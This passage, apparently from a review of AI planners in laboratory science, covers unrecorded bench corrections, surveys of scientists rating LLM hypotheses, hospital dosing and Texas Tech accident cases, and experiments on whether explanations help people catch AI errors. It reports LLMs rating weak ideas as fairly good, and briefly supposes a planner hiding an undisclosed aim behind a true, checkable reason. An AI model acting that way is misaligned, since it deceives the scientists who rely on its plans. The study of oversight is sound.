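*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that work with physical experiments, distinguishes the conditions that a system commands, the conditions that actually occur and the conditions that instruments observe. The first two differ when a scientist corrects a plan without recording the change. Suppose that a plan says to heat a sample for 30 minutes, and a scientist who knows that this is too short heats it for an hour. If the experiment works and the record contains only the instruction and the result, 30 minutes will appear to be enough, and the AI may suggest 20 next time. Another laboratory that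 follows the published plan exactly will fail and may blame its own technique.

Xu and colleagues treat a capability that a paper doesn't mention as unrecorded, not as absent. The same caution applies to changes at the bench. When a paper mentions no departures from an AI's protocol, the scientists may have followed it exactly, or they may have made small adjustments that seemed too ordinary to write down. *Biomni* is unusual in stating that the scientist followed the protocol exactly.

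Comparing people with a robot could help to measure what people add. OpenAI had both run the standard cloning method and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improvement was similar, at 2.39-fold for people and 2.13-fold for the robot, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies overall. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise liquid handling and temperature control, and that it did not reproduce some details of how people handle cells. Those details may include steps that no protocol mentions, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the robot's imprecision. A more precise robot would make the difference easier to interpret.

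Planners can also check for changes before work begins. At key points, ProtoPilot can prompt the user to report whether the materials are available, whether the instruments can do what the plan requires and whether anything needs adjusting. A check like this would have recorded the swap in the Robin project before the experiment started, but it would not capture the extra minute of mixing that an experienced scientist adds without thinking.

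## Surveys of scientists and reports of wrong instructions carried out

Published accounts of projects rarely record what the person at the bench doubted or changed without saying so. Researchers can survey scientists about what they think of AI's work. Accident investigators study far fewer people, but they can establish what each person saw, whom they could have asked and why they went ahead.

### What scientists think of AI's ideas

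Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge AI-generated ideas about their own research. For each paper, the researchers gave 26 LLMs the puzzle it addressed and the relevant background, but not the scientists' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. The scientists then rated five of these on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers.

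One of the two meanings of "no" in the title is a null hypothesis, a proposal that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every LLM did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed one, none of the LLMs did.

The other is rejecting a weak idea. Bao and colleagues had three AI models rate hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated almost everything as fairly good. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly changed this. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was no higher than 0.35 on any question, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

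If an AI planner proposes weak experiments and a second AI approves them, only people can stop them. A scientist who asks the planner whether an odd step is correct may also get a yes that is little evidence that it is.

LLMs seem to reject bad work more reliably when they have a definite standard to apply. A chemist agreed with nearly all the verdicts of a partly LLM-based audit of ReTRACE's synthesis routes. Training can help too. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and in 69% of comparisons between two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel. Peer reviewers agreed with one another 61% of the time on the different task of comparing conference papers. The general-purpose models in the survey are also well behind current ones.

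The scientists were themselves biased toward hypotheses that seemed likely to be true and resembled their own work, and they gave much less weight to novelty. At the bench, the same bias would lead people to question sound but unfamiliar steps.

Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses as no less novel, feasible or probable than other scientists did. This looks like a difference in response bias rather than sensitivity, but nobody tested which hypotheses were true. If senior scientists approve the plans and junior ones carry them out, the senior scientists, who are more reluctant, may never see a step that looks wrong only when someone tries it in the lab.

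Rating a hypothesis is also much easier than refusing an instruction. The respondents knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and they faced no consequences for giving low scores. Scientists can evidently be critical when asked, but someone carrying out a plan usually has to raise criticisms without being asked.

Another survey suggests that many scientists are poorly prepared to check AI output. In the 2025 survey, cited by Aiken (2026), 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Aiken blames incentives that reward speed and volume, which would explain why researchers use tools they don't particularly trust.

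Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) expects a wave of AI-generated ideas and says the biggest question AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate them.

If AI saved a scientist an hour a week, the scientist would have time for six ten-minute questions. But a scientist with a long queue of experiments may prefer to spend that hour on the next experiment. The survey figures that Aiken cites don't show which happens, because they cover use, training and expectations, not how often people check.

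### What self-reports can hide

Asking scientists how often they check AI output would help, but even honest answers could be wrong. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence, because she feels her mind is active. Requarth admits that he also judges whether AI is influencing him by whether it *feels* that way.

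That feeling is unreliable. In one experiment that Requarth cites, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it. In another, people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance and judged it less accurately. A survey about checking could therefore make experienced scientists look more careful than they are.

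Requarth also distinguishes noticing a wrong suggestion from noticing that the AI has changed how one sees the problem. Someone can reject every suggestion and still end up working on the questions the AI raised. Likewise, a scientist carrying out an AI's plan might correct a wrong concentration and truthfully report having checked every step, but never ask why the plan measures one thing and not another.

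Most of this evidence comes from people outside science. Requarth accepts that scientific training may offer some protection, but says nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking changes without their noticing.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, came to a University of California hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he received 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic instead of one. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the physicians, pharmacist and nurse all followed the order because the electronic record showed that dose. Robert Wachter, a physician at the same hospital, later interviewed the staff and wrote a book about the case, *The Digital Doctor*.

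According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the order should have been for one 160-milligram tablet, but a simple input error changed it to 38.5 tablets. A reader's comment on the blog Rough Type gives the boy's weight as 38.5 kilograms. At that weight, a dose of 160 milligrams per kilogram would be exactly 38.5 tablets, so the software probably treated the total dose as a dose per kilogram.

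| Who handled the order | What they had in front of them | Whom they could have asked | Why the order went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | The wrong dose and an alert | The pharmacist | Clinicians often overrode alerts because there were so many |
| The pharmacist | The same dose and an alert | The doctor | The same flood of alerts |
| The dispensing robot | An order it could fill | Nobody | The hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check of the robot's work |
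| The nurse | A pile of sealed tablets | The head nurse | The head nurse was busy, and a barcode scan confirmed the dose |
| The patient | Half a cup of tablets | The nurse | His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills |

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, came closest to stopping it. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of checking with the head nurse. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months but was filling in on an unfamiliar ward that night. Interrupting a busy stranger is harder than asking a familiar colleague, and Levitt had an easier check available. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the dose.

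The scan compared the tablets with an order that was itself wrong, so it could have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a mistake made before the order reached the robot. An executor who asks an AI planner to confirm its own instruction relies on a similar check.

Levitt also wondered whether the boy was on a research programme, though nobody had told her he was. Her guess explained the dose plausibly enough for her to continue.

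The same guess, that an odd order is part of an experiment, is harder to dismiss in a hospital that does run experiments. Relias Media's *Medication errors* describes a chemotherapy overdose in Massachusetts for which a licensing board held three pharmacists responsible, because they had not read the study protocol before dispensing the drug. The board let them keep their licences because it recognised that doses are hard to judge in a hospital that makes heavy use of experimental protocols. The correct dose was written about halfway through a thick document, and a pharmacist quoted in the article thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to stop and read it all. In a research laboratory, almost any odd step could be part of the experiment, so people carrying out a plan have the same excuse for following an instruction that looks wrong.

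Rough Type argues that a pharmacist or technician packing the tablets by hand would almost certainly have noticed the error, and that the robot's sealed, barcoded packages made the dose look official. That is plausible, although a pharmacist had already processed the order without stopping it. The pharmacist saw the dose as a number on a screen, however, and Levitt, who held the 39 tablets, did have doubts.

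Physical signs of an error do not always stop people, however. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 milligrams of an anti-seizure drug as 8,000. The right dose needed four vials, and the dose the nurse gave would have needed 32. The patient died within minutes. A laboratory should therefore not count on an unusual volume to alert its staff to an error.

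Warnings also don't help much when most of them are trivial. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* quotes a Harvard researcher's estimate that clinicians ignore between 49% and 96% of safety notifications. Ignoring useless alerts saves time, but clinicians who get into the habit can also ignore a vital one.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a case in which staff carried out a wrong dosing instruction. A patient arrived at a rehabilitation facility with a heart-drug dose that was ten times too high. The admitting doctor converted the dose correctly from milligrams to micrograms, which kept the error. The facility's software then warned the pharmacist that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy required a call to the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and a nurse recorded giving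 the drug.

Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are". He thinks that, on balance, the technology makes care better and safer, so deferring to it usually helps. He told AHRQ PSNet that in many earlier investigations of errors, someone had said computers would make things better. Computers probably prevented some errors, but they also made this error possible.

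### The explosion at Texas Tech

In the 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University, the students chose the dangerous step themselves rather than following a wrong instruction. The case is still relevant because it happened in a research laboratory and the investigators found out what the students knew and whom they had consulted.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reports that a fifth-year graduate student lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury when an explosive compound detonated. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) reports that the blast also damaged the laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security funded the project, which aimed to improve explosives detection. The student had never worked with such materials before joining the project, and had prepared by reading the literature.

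The two professors in charge had limited the amount anyone could make to 100 milligrams. They told some students about the limit in person and assumed the senior ones would pass it on. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The fifth-year student was working with a first-year student he mentored. They needed more material for their tests than one small batch provided and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about ten grams at once. This was 100 times the professors' limit and more than 30 times what the students considered normal. In their experience, small amounts were safe under certain conditions, and they assumed that a large amount would be too. They didn't ask the professors, and no rule required them to. The first-year student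 was badly placed to object to the plan because the other student was both more experienced and a mentor.

Later, the older student put on goggles to break up clumps in the product. He took them off when he had finished, then went back without them to stir the product once more, and it detonated. People in the laboratory and the professors decided for themselves when to wear goggles, based on how dangerous a task seemed.

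The scientific reason for making a large batch was sound, because one batch would supply every test and remove any doubt about differences between batches. An AI planner could truthfully give the same reason for a ten-gram batch. An executor who judged the step by its scientific purpose would find nothing wrong, because the danger was unrelated to that purpose.

A planner could do better than the professors in one respect by printing the limit in every protocol, but it would first need the limit, which nobody had written down.

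### Whether junior staff speak up

The experiments on challenging a superior mostly involved hospital trainees. The Texas Tech investigation covers only one department, but it gives some idea of why a junior scientist might stay silent even when nobody is giving orders.

Students there had to decide for themselves when to consult a professor. The Board points out that this works only if they can tell when they need someone with more experience, which takes some of the experience they lack. The weekly group meetings were a natural place to ask, but they dealt mainly with results, so a student could present the outcome of a dangerous procedure without anyone discussing the procedure.

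University safety staff who inspected the chemistry laboratories frequently found violations and reported them to the professors and the head of department, who often did nothing. The inspectors had no power to close a laboratory. Some professors thought the reports were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. A student who noticed how professors treated the inspectors would have had little reason to expect a better response to their own concerns.

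Education may also contribute. The Board quotes the chemists Hill and Finster, who argue that undergraduates don't have to think about safety because whoever wrote the procedure has already done so, and that this in effect trains them not to think about it. Graduate research is supposed to break the habit, since students have to design their own experiments. A scientist who receives complete protocols from an AI planner is again in the undergraduate's position, except that the procedure may be new and may never have been carried out safely.

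A first-year student might find it easier to ask an AI planner about a step they don't understand. It doesn't respond angrily and has no say over anyone's career, so the student can ask basic questions without embarrassment. Refusing a step is harder, because the student may then have to explain to a professor why the experiment has not been done.

### The errors that never reach a report

None of these incidents involved an AI planner, and a laboratory accident involving one might be hard to find. When the Board investigated Texas Tech, the US had no national system for tracking accidents and near misses in university laboratories. The Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 such incidents since 2001. More than 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers worked in academic laboratories at the time.

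The Texas Tech students' notebooks had no dates and did not always give the amounts used, so the Board relied mainly on interviews. If an AI planner had written the procedure, its instructions would probably still be on file. But without a record of what the executor did, an investigator could not tell whether the plan or an unrecorded correction to it had caused the accident.

Reports of harm also leave out the mistakes that people caught, so they can't show how often people catch them. In a hospital with one recorded overdose, nurses might have stopped 99 other wrong orders that year, which is a catch rate of 99%, or they might have received only one wrong order and followed it, which is a rate of zero. The reports also omit wrong steps that people followed without causing injury. In a laboratory, most of the wrong steps that people follow may be of this kind, since a bad step usually results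 in a failed experiment.

The record is also incomplete because some incidents are never published. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the physician and blogger Skeptical Scalpel (2015) commends Wachter and the hospital for making the San Francisco overdose public, and the staff and the family for letting others tell their stories. An institution that feared a lawsuit or bad publicity might well have not disclosed it.

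The Texas Tech groups had caught a similar mistake about three years before the explosion. A student had mixed up units and made far too much of an explosive compound. At a group meeting, a professor asked how much there was, was told 30 grams, and immediately divided it into smaller, safer quantities. The student who was later injured was in the laboratory and saw this happen. Nobody reported the mistake outside the research groups, and it became public only because the explosion led to an investigation.

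## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

The professor at Texas Tech caught the 30-gram mistake by asking for one number. An AI planner could provide such numbers and its reasons unprompted by attaching a justification to every step.

People disagree about what adding an explanation would do. It might expose a flaw. For example, someone who reads that a sample needs long heating because the compound is stable, and who knows that it isn't, would spot the mistake. Or it might make a wrong instruction more convincing, because people take the presence of a reason as a sign that the step makes sense. If explanations expose flaws, people's ability to tell wrong instructions from right ones, measured as sensitivity (d′), should rise. If explanations only persuade, people should question all instructions less often, whether right or wrong, and d′ should not change. Overall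 accuracy alone can't distinguish these two effects.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that people accept worthless reasons comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In a university library, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason and told others either "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

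| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. The researchers concluded that people respond to a request's form when agreeing is easy and think about its content when agreeing takes effort.

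Popular accounts usually leave out the large favours and conclude that any reason will do. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), objects to this and also finds the data too noisy to support much. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, and the contrast between small and large favours has a standard error of 19. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Folkes reported four similar studies that did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

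If the original pattern is real, an empty justification would be most persuasive for quick, routine steps. Such steps can still be dangerous in a laboratory, where adding the wrong reagent is as easy as adding the right one. The study also measured only persuasion. Participants had no error to catch, because letting a stranger use the copier first isn't a mistake.

### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

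For several years, experiments found that people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people and the AI together. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it raises their score, even if it makes them trust the AI blindly.

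Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. In studies with 1,626 people, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, accuracy was similar without the explanation (89%) and with it (88%), because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on the logic questions.

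The logic questions resemble an AI-generated plan more closely than the reviews do, because even wrong suggestions came with a competent argument. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer option, and an LLM can do the same for almost any step in a plan.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, while scientists carrying out an AI's plan seldom get feedback that quickly.

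### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason for these disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that most experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the original task. An explanation should help when it makes checking take much less effort than redoing the work.

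They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably change how often people followed wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were tedious to follow square by square, and people who received them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. People also followed fewer wrong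 suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent.

A simple calculation with invented figures reproduces this pattern. Suppose that one step in 50 of a plan is wrong, that following a wrong step wastes 1,000 minutes, and that a check always finds the error. Following a step without checking it then wastes 20 minutes on average.

| Kind of step | Time to work it out alone | Time to check the explanation | Cheapest course |
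|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Check, with or without the explanation |
| Hard, with an explanation that is quick to check | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Check the explanation |
| Hard, with an explanation that is slow to check | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | Follow without checking |

In the last row, checking the plan with the explanation takes 45 minutes, compared with 60 to redo the work. But following the plan blindly loses only 20 minutes on average, so the explanation changes nothing. To be worthwhile, checking must take less time than both redoing the work and the average loss from skipping the check. The second condition becomes the harder one to meet as planners improve and that loss shrinks.

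Fok and Weld (2023) make a broader version of the argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. They hold that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and they compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle. For example, colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection.

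They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together performed better than either did alone.

| | Outperformed both | Outperformed both, but also did so without explanations | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Most of the 24 explanations in the bottom row described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that most influenced the answer. Such a list can be accurate and still give people no way to tell whether the answer is right.

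Fok and Weld also point out that even in a maze, a wrong explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If the proposed path goes through a wall, another path might still lead to the same exit. Likewise, a bad reason for a step in a protocol doesn't prove that the step is bad. It gives the executor grounds to ask about the step, but not to change it silently.

### A visible flaw that clinicians did not use

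A medical trial casts doubt on the idea that easy checks are enough. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

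Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report in *From model failure to system harm* that clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Adding explanations in the form of images did not significantly reduce the harm. The explanations openly showed that the models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (e-HAIL, University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

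A clinician who recognised this could have ignored the AI and diagnosed the patient unaided, which should have restored most of the lost accuracy. So the effort of finding the right diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Many clinicians probably saw the highlighted area without realising what it meant, since nothing in the image indicated that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia. People without specialist knowledge may be unable to make a check that a specialist could make in seconds.

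The trial also bears on whether an explanation has to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the AI actually reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions, because a person who can verify the answer doesn't need to know where it came from. They seem to be right about slips in a protocol, where it doesn't matter whether the planner used the stated arithmetic as long as it is correct. Faithfulness matters much more if a step serves an undisclosed aim, because the planner could give a different reason that is true and easy to check, and the executor would verify it and carry on.

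### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

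Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the short answer nor the list was reliably better than no AI.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists judging better whether the AI was right. Their data on how often radiologists followed the AI only partly support this. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the first and last columns of percentages. Radiologists are counted as questioning GPT-4's diagnosis whenever their own differed from it, or from the first diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a list.

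| Format | Followed: right diagnosis, right explanation | Followed: right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Followed: wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% | 1.8 |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% | 1.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much better than the list but no better than the short answer. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time whether or not they could read the flawed reasoning behind it. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was flawed, slightly more often than when it was sound. This suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning for mistakes. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and skimmed the reasoning.

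Part of the 7.2-point gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, one more correct case could add up to 4.5 points. Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed just the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, but the reasoning had no significant benefit.

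They object that this comparison drops the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. A separate statistical model, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Each of the two groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists, too few to settle the question. Step-by-step reasoning may well improve diagnoses, but the evidence that it helps radiologists catch errors is weak.

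The list of five options misled radiologists the most. When its first choice was wrong, they followed it 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five options makes people less likely to think of a sixth. An AI planner that presents its preferred step alongside several rejected ones might have the same effect.

People with less experience may be more exposed to bad explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from wrong ones, so they would have been poor judges of when to ask for help. The radiologists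 had 13.6 years of medical experience on average and could check GPT-4's account against their own reading of a scan. The trials used different materials, so experience may not be the only reason for the difference in results, but the difference fits the earlier finding that junior radiology residents were much easier to mislead than senior ones.

### Better scores without better error-catching

An experiment from November 2026, which Spitzer also worked on, shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone find a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Each participant saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

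With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same change would have lowered their accuracy.

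Even the best group averaged 66.9%, so people would have done better by accepting everything. Similarly, if a laboratory with a good planner introduced justifications and more of its experiments then succeeded, it might conclude that its staff had become better at checking, when they had only stopped interfering with sound steps. Interfering less with sound steps is a real benefit, but it would not protect the laboratory against a dangerous step.

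Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. They chose the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as a reason to follow the advice. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Participants who saw the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who did not. Some novices in the computer-based biology study also felt reassured when several models agreed. A justification that lists several supporting reasons could have the same effect, even if one model produced them all.

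Estimating used-car prices is a fair test of the checking hypothesis, and the result fits it. An explanation can point to high mileage or a scratched door, but a person still has to compare the car with others on sale to verify the price. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

### Showing the evidence instead

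If people need something they can verify, showing them the evidence might be better than explaining the conclusion. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

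The table sets these results beside those for used cars. It counts any decision not to use the AI's advice as questioning it.

| Task and explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.3 |
| Used cars, written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.3 |
| Claims, no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 1.0 |
| Claims, reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.0 |
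| Claims, reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.0 |

The differences between the groups that judged claims were not statistically significant, so they may be noise. But sensitivity barely changed in either experiment. Reasons for the conclusion were associated with slightly more agreement overall, and reasons for the AI's certainty with slightly less. If the decrease is real, a planner that explained its doubts would get more questions from executors, but those questions would be no more likely to target actual errors.

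Explanations also changed what people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one. An explanation can therefore lead people to skip some of the evidence it summarises, which matters if the summary is wrong. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and one wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

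Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge an AI's output. Their participants named evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that having them reduced overreliance. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed fewer wrong answers when an LLM listed its sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The mere presence of a reputable link may have influenced them. If so, listing sources would do little to protect people when an LLM cites a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain.

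The experiment gives better evidence on the convenience of checking. In earlier studies that provided external links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. In this experiment, the documents were in the same window, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. The checking hypothesis predicts this difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Even following a link to a paper is a lot of trouble for a scientist wearing gloves at the bench.

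Participants who read the evidence did not necessarily judge it well. The researchers withheld the names of the sources to avoid bias, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. Choosing to do more research also had no downside for participants, whereas a scientist carrying out a plan who stops to investigate delays the experiment.

### Which steps an explanation could make easier to check

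The experiments suggest that explanations help only when they make the AI's answer easy to check, and that even then they may not help. Highlighted paths helped in large mazes, where they saved a great deal of searching. Explanations did little for used-car prices, where people still had to do the work of verifying. But clinicians' performance did not recover when images showed that a biased AI was focusing on bones. The Greek teachers could have found the fair grade by counting five answers, yet they still drifted towards the wrong suggestion. People also need to know what they are looking at and have some reason to look. The maze participants met both conditions, because they knew that nobody can walk through a wall and had learned while practising with the AI that it made mistakes.

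No experiment in this section involved trained scientists following a protocol, so applying the hypothesis to laboratory work is partly guesswork. It seems most promising for calculations. If a plan shows the calculation behind a volume, the executor can repeat it in a minute instead of working out the dilution from scratch, and can notice a wrong unit. A claim that an instrument tolerates a certain temperature is also quick to check if the plan cites the right page of the manual.

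Reasons for choosing a method are harder to check. An AI-generated plan might include the claim that a gentler reaction will protect a fragile part of a molecule. An experienced chemist can judge that claim almost at once and use it to check the plan, but a technician may find it just as convincing when it is false.

Hazards need to be considered separately, because a reason can pass every check without mentioning the danger, as was the case with the students' reason for making one large batch at Texas Tech.

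When an AI-generated plan proposes a condition that nobody has tried, the only way to fully check the idea is to run the experiment. No explanation can make a full check less work than the experiment itself, and a scientist who insisted on verifying the idea first would never begin. The scientist can still check the arithmetic and whether the experiment would be safe if the idea turned out to be wrong.

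## Requiring a justification for each experiment, and the alternatives

A laboratory that wants its AI planner to justify each experiment has to decide what the justifications must contain. If any reason is acceptable, an LLM can write a sentence that sounds right but gives the scientist carrying out the plan nothing to check.

### Three justifications for one odd temperature

In this invented example, a planner is studying how baker's yeast makes fruity aroma compounds. The group always grows its yeast at 30°C, but the new plan has the executor keep three flasks at 15°C for 48 hours. The worst likely outcome is two lost days.

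An empty justification repeats the instruction in other words:

> Incubate the flasks at 15°C because this experiment calls for a temperature of 15°C.

A fluent one sounds like science:

> A lower temperature moderates the metabolism of the yeast and favours a balanced build-up of aroma compounds, which gives a cleaner and more reproducible result.

A checkable one takes a few more lines:

> We are deliberately using 15°C instead of our usual 30°C to find out whether slow growth leaves more aroma compounds in the broth. Yeast from the same stock doubled about every eight hours at 15°C in notebook entry 41, so a starting cloudiness reading of 0.01 should rise to about 0.6 after 48 hours. Keep a fourth flask at 30°C for comparison. If the cool flasks read below 0.2 at 48 hours and the warm one has grown, stop and tell the group, and do not raise the temperature.

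| What the executor may want to know | Empty | Fluent | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
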